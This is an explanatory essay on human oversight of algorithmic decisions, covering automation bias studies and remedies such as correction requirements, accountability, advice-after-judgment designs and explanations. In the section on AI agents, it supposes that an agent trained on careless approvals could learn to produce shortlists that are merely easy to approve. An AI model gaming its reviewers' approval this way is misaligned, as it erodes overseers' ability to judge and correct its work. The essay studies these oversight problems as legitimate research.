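Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. These policies rest on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green found hardly any evidence for it.

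Some evidence suggests that human review can fail. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favor release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight makes bad tools easier to adopt. Allegheny County defended its child protection score partly by saying that workers would use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If human review doesn't work, it falsely reassures the public, and front-line workers get the blame when the tool fails.

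People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny screeners avoided many of the mistakes that wrong scores could have caused, which Green acknowledges as an exception. In the later Colorado trial, teams that often departed from the score seem to have protected children better with it than without it. But Green's second step requires only that people often fail to catch errors and that an agency can't assume its own staff will do better. The evidence from earlier sections supports this.

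### The case for keeping discretion

The best argument for discretion is that a social worker could not tell from even a perfect prediction of a child's risk whether an investigation would help. This argument does not depend on people being good at spotting a model's errors.

Green gives other reasons for valuing discretion. Public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and rules written in advance fit new situations badly. Many people also believe officials should respond to each person's circumstances. Suppose a family scores 19 because of problems the mother has since overcome. She has a claim to be heard, but hearing her is pointless unless somebody has the authority to act on what she says.

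A judge who detains a defendant against a tool's advice may be predicting badly, or may be considering something the tool ignores, such as a threat to a witness. Treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score is harder to defend, unless the cases differed in some other relevant way. Judges' use of discretion therefore needs supervision, as well as the tool itself.

Green does not want to hand decisions over to algorithms. He proposes that an agency be required to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after public review before using it. The Colorado trial produced roughly this kind of evidence, but it took 16 months and few agencies could repeat it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive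 experiments. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button, but it can't measure how well people use it.

### Two ways to reduce wrong following

A remedy for automation bias should make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject good advice. The table shows two hypothetical remedies applied to the invented worker from the first section, who decides 100 cases with advice that is right in 80.

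| | Correct when the advice is right (80 cases) | Correct when the advice is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Remedy that helps the worker find errors | 76 | 11 | 87 |
| Remedy that makes the worker doubt all advice | 68 | 11 | 79 |

Both remedies cut the number of times the worker follows wrong advice from 15 to nine, but the second leaves the worker less accurate than before. Because the advice is right four times as often as it is wrong, a drop of one percentage point in how often the worker follows right advice cancels out a drop of four points in how often the worker follows wrong advice. An agency might still accept the second remedy if it considers some errors worse than others, for example if it would rather make several unnecessary visits than miss one injured child.

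### When disagreeing takes more work

Employers often make it harder to disagree with an algorithm than to agree with it, for instance by requiring written reasons only for overrides. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this in the data-labelling experiment mentioned in the first section. The participants were Americans who did paid tasks online, not professionals in the field. For each of ten tables from company reports, they judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was right. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The results come from the last seven tables, for which four of the AI's figures were wrong.

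People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise the increase in wrong figures accepted and say that the requirement reduced engagement. The requirement made people less willing to object, but no less accurate overall. That reluctance could be dangerous where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

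An employer could remove this imbalance by asking workers for a short reason both when they agree with the advice and when they disagree. Beck and colleagues did not test this. Workers might give stock phrases, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without noticing what they were.

### Paying people or holding them to account

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to how often they accepted wrong figures or rejected right ones. It was small, and most people could expect to miss it. Money also can't help someone who doesn't know enough to recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

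Having to answer to another person may reduce automation bias more than a small bonus does. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on students in a flight simulation. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They also had little reason to reject good advice, because they could confirm a correct prompt by glancing at an accurate gauge.

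*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But these pilots may simply have been more conscientious, in which case an employer could not create the same effect with a rule.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to explain. The English police officers thought they would have to explain themselves only if they ignored a high score, which encourages people to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. A supervisor who asked which records an officer had read, whatever the officer decided, would put less pressure on the officer to decide a particular way.

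### A judgment before the advice

A social worker who sees a low risk score before opening a family's file may read the file assuming that the family is safe. To prevent this, an agency could hide the score until the worker has recorded their own assessment.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people making decisions about the nutritional content of meals. One design asked people for their own answer before showing the advice, another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The designs were also more effective for people who enjoy demanding thought, so they might be least effective for the reviewers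 who most need help. The participants were lay people, and their task was much simpler than assessing a family.

Judging a case before seeing the advice could also make people reject it even when it is good. This may have happened in Douglas County, where teams were supposed to reach a view before looking at the score and rarely changed that view afterwards.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

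Explanations often fail to reduce reliance on wrong advice because reading them is extra work. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), argued that people weigh that effort against the benefit. They ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards for accuracy also had this effect, unlike the bonus in the emissions experiment.

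The participants did not need professional expertise to follow a path through a maze. In the experiment with Dutch police officers, giving reasons for the algorithm's advice made no significant difference, perhaps because officers had nothing new to check. A more useful explanation of a risk score might link to the three entries in a family's records that raised it most. A social worker could check these in a minute and might find, for example, that two were about a different child with the same name.

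Such links would help with a score that was too high, but not with a warning that never reached the model. They could also draw the worker's attention to those three entries and away from the rest of the file, so commission errors might fall while omission errors rise.

### Training people about the bias

Skitka's follow-up experiment came close to directly testing Article 14's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias. Telling students about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A similar warning might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a danger when the score is low. The evidence for preparing reviewers with an implicit association test is even weaker.

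Seeing a system fail may not make people more careful. Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups treated later figures. Some participants may not have noticed the early errors. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. But the researchers measured these attitudes without trying to change them, so the result doesn't show that training staff to be sceptical would improve accuracy.

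Training in the work itself may be more useful than a general warning about AI, because participants mostly missed the errors that they needed to know the reporting rules to catch. Likewise, a recruiter who doesn't understand a job can't tell that a plausible summary has left out an applicant's most relevant experience.

### Whether remedies give workers more control

A remedy can reduce automation bias and still make the work more alienating. Suppose an agency requires social workers to write a 100-word justification whenever they close a report with a high risk score. They may read the file more carefully and make better decisions. But they also lose time they could have spent with families, and they have to justify disagreeing with the score but not agreeing with it. An agency that measured only accuracy would consider the remedy a success, even if it left staff feeling more powerless.

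*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that designers should treat the reviewer's mental needs as being as important as the system's abilities. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. The reviewer has to follow actions in quick succession, remember the plan and foresee what might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that after many requests, people tend to approve without paying attention, and that they lose practice at the underlying job.

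Poor oversight could also make the system worse. One of the recruiters interviewed moved an AI agent's choices on to interviews "almost blindly". If a developer trained the agent on such approvals as evidence of good choices, the agent could learn to produce shortlists that were easy to approve.

The argument is less convincing for risk scores, which give the worker one number per case. Allegheny screeners who had always worked with a score coped with the fault about as well as their senior colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues also propose many remedies without testing them, but their list is useful for thinking about workers' control. Workers would have more control if they could choose whether and when to see advice. Regularly handling cases without AI would preserve their skills, provided managers allowed for the extra time.

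Other proposals would give managers more control over workers. Software could record whether a reviewer has begun to approve cases faster or disagree less often, which might be a sign of fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. An agency could also plant errors to see whether staff catch them, but only in closed cases, because a false score on a live one could endanger a child. Staff would probably accept the test more readily if the results were used only for training.

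### Oversight as a relationship

These remedies mostly concern one person using one system. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between people, including professionals, developers and the people affected by the decisions. In this account, professionals develop their expertise partly by talking to each other. A precise-looking score or a fluent summary can make them less inclined to ask a colleague, and so weaken the knowledge they need to question the system's output.

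This is a theoretical essay, and the evidence from child protection does not show that discussing scores in teams improves decisions. But talking to a colleague could address both bias and alienation, because it brings in a second opinion and reduces isolation. Contact with the people affected can also provide evidence that a reviewer could not get from the screen, as it might have in Angela Lipps's case.

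Banks also wants professionals and developers to work together on the data and design of AI systems. This might have helped in Allegheny, where the fault lasted until February 2019, more than two years after the tool was introduced. Screeners often made decisions that fitted the correct score better than the one displayed, which may have protected children but didn't repair the tool. If screeners had regularly sent the developers examples of scores that looked wrong, someone might have noticed that families with several earlier reports were scoring as if they had none. The screeners would then have had some influence over the tool as well as over individual cases.
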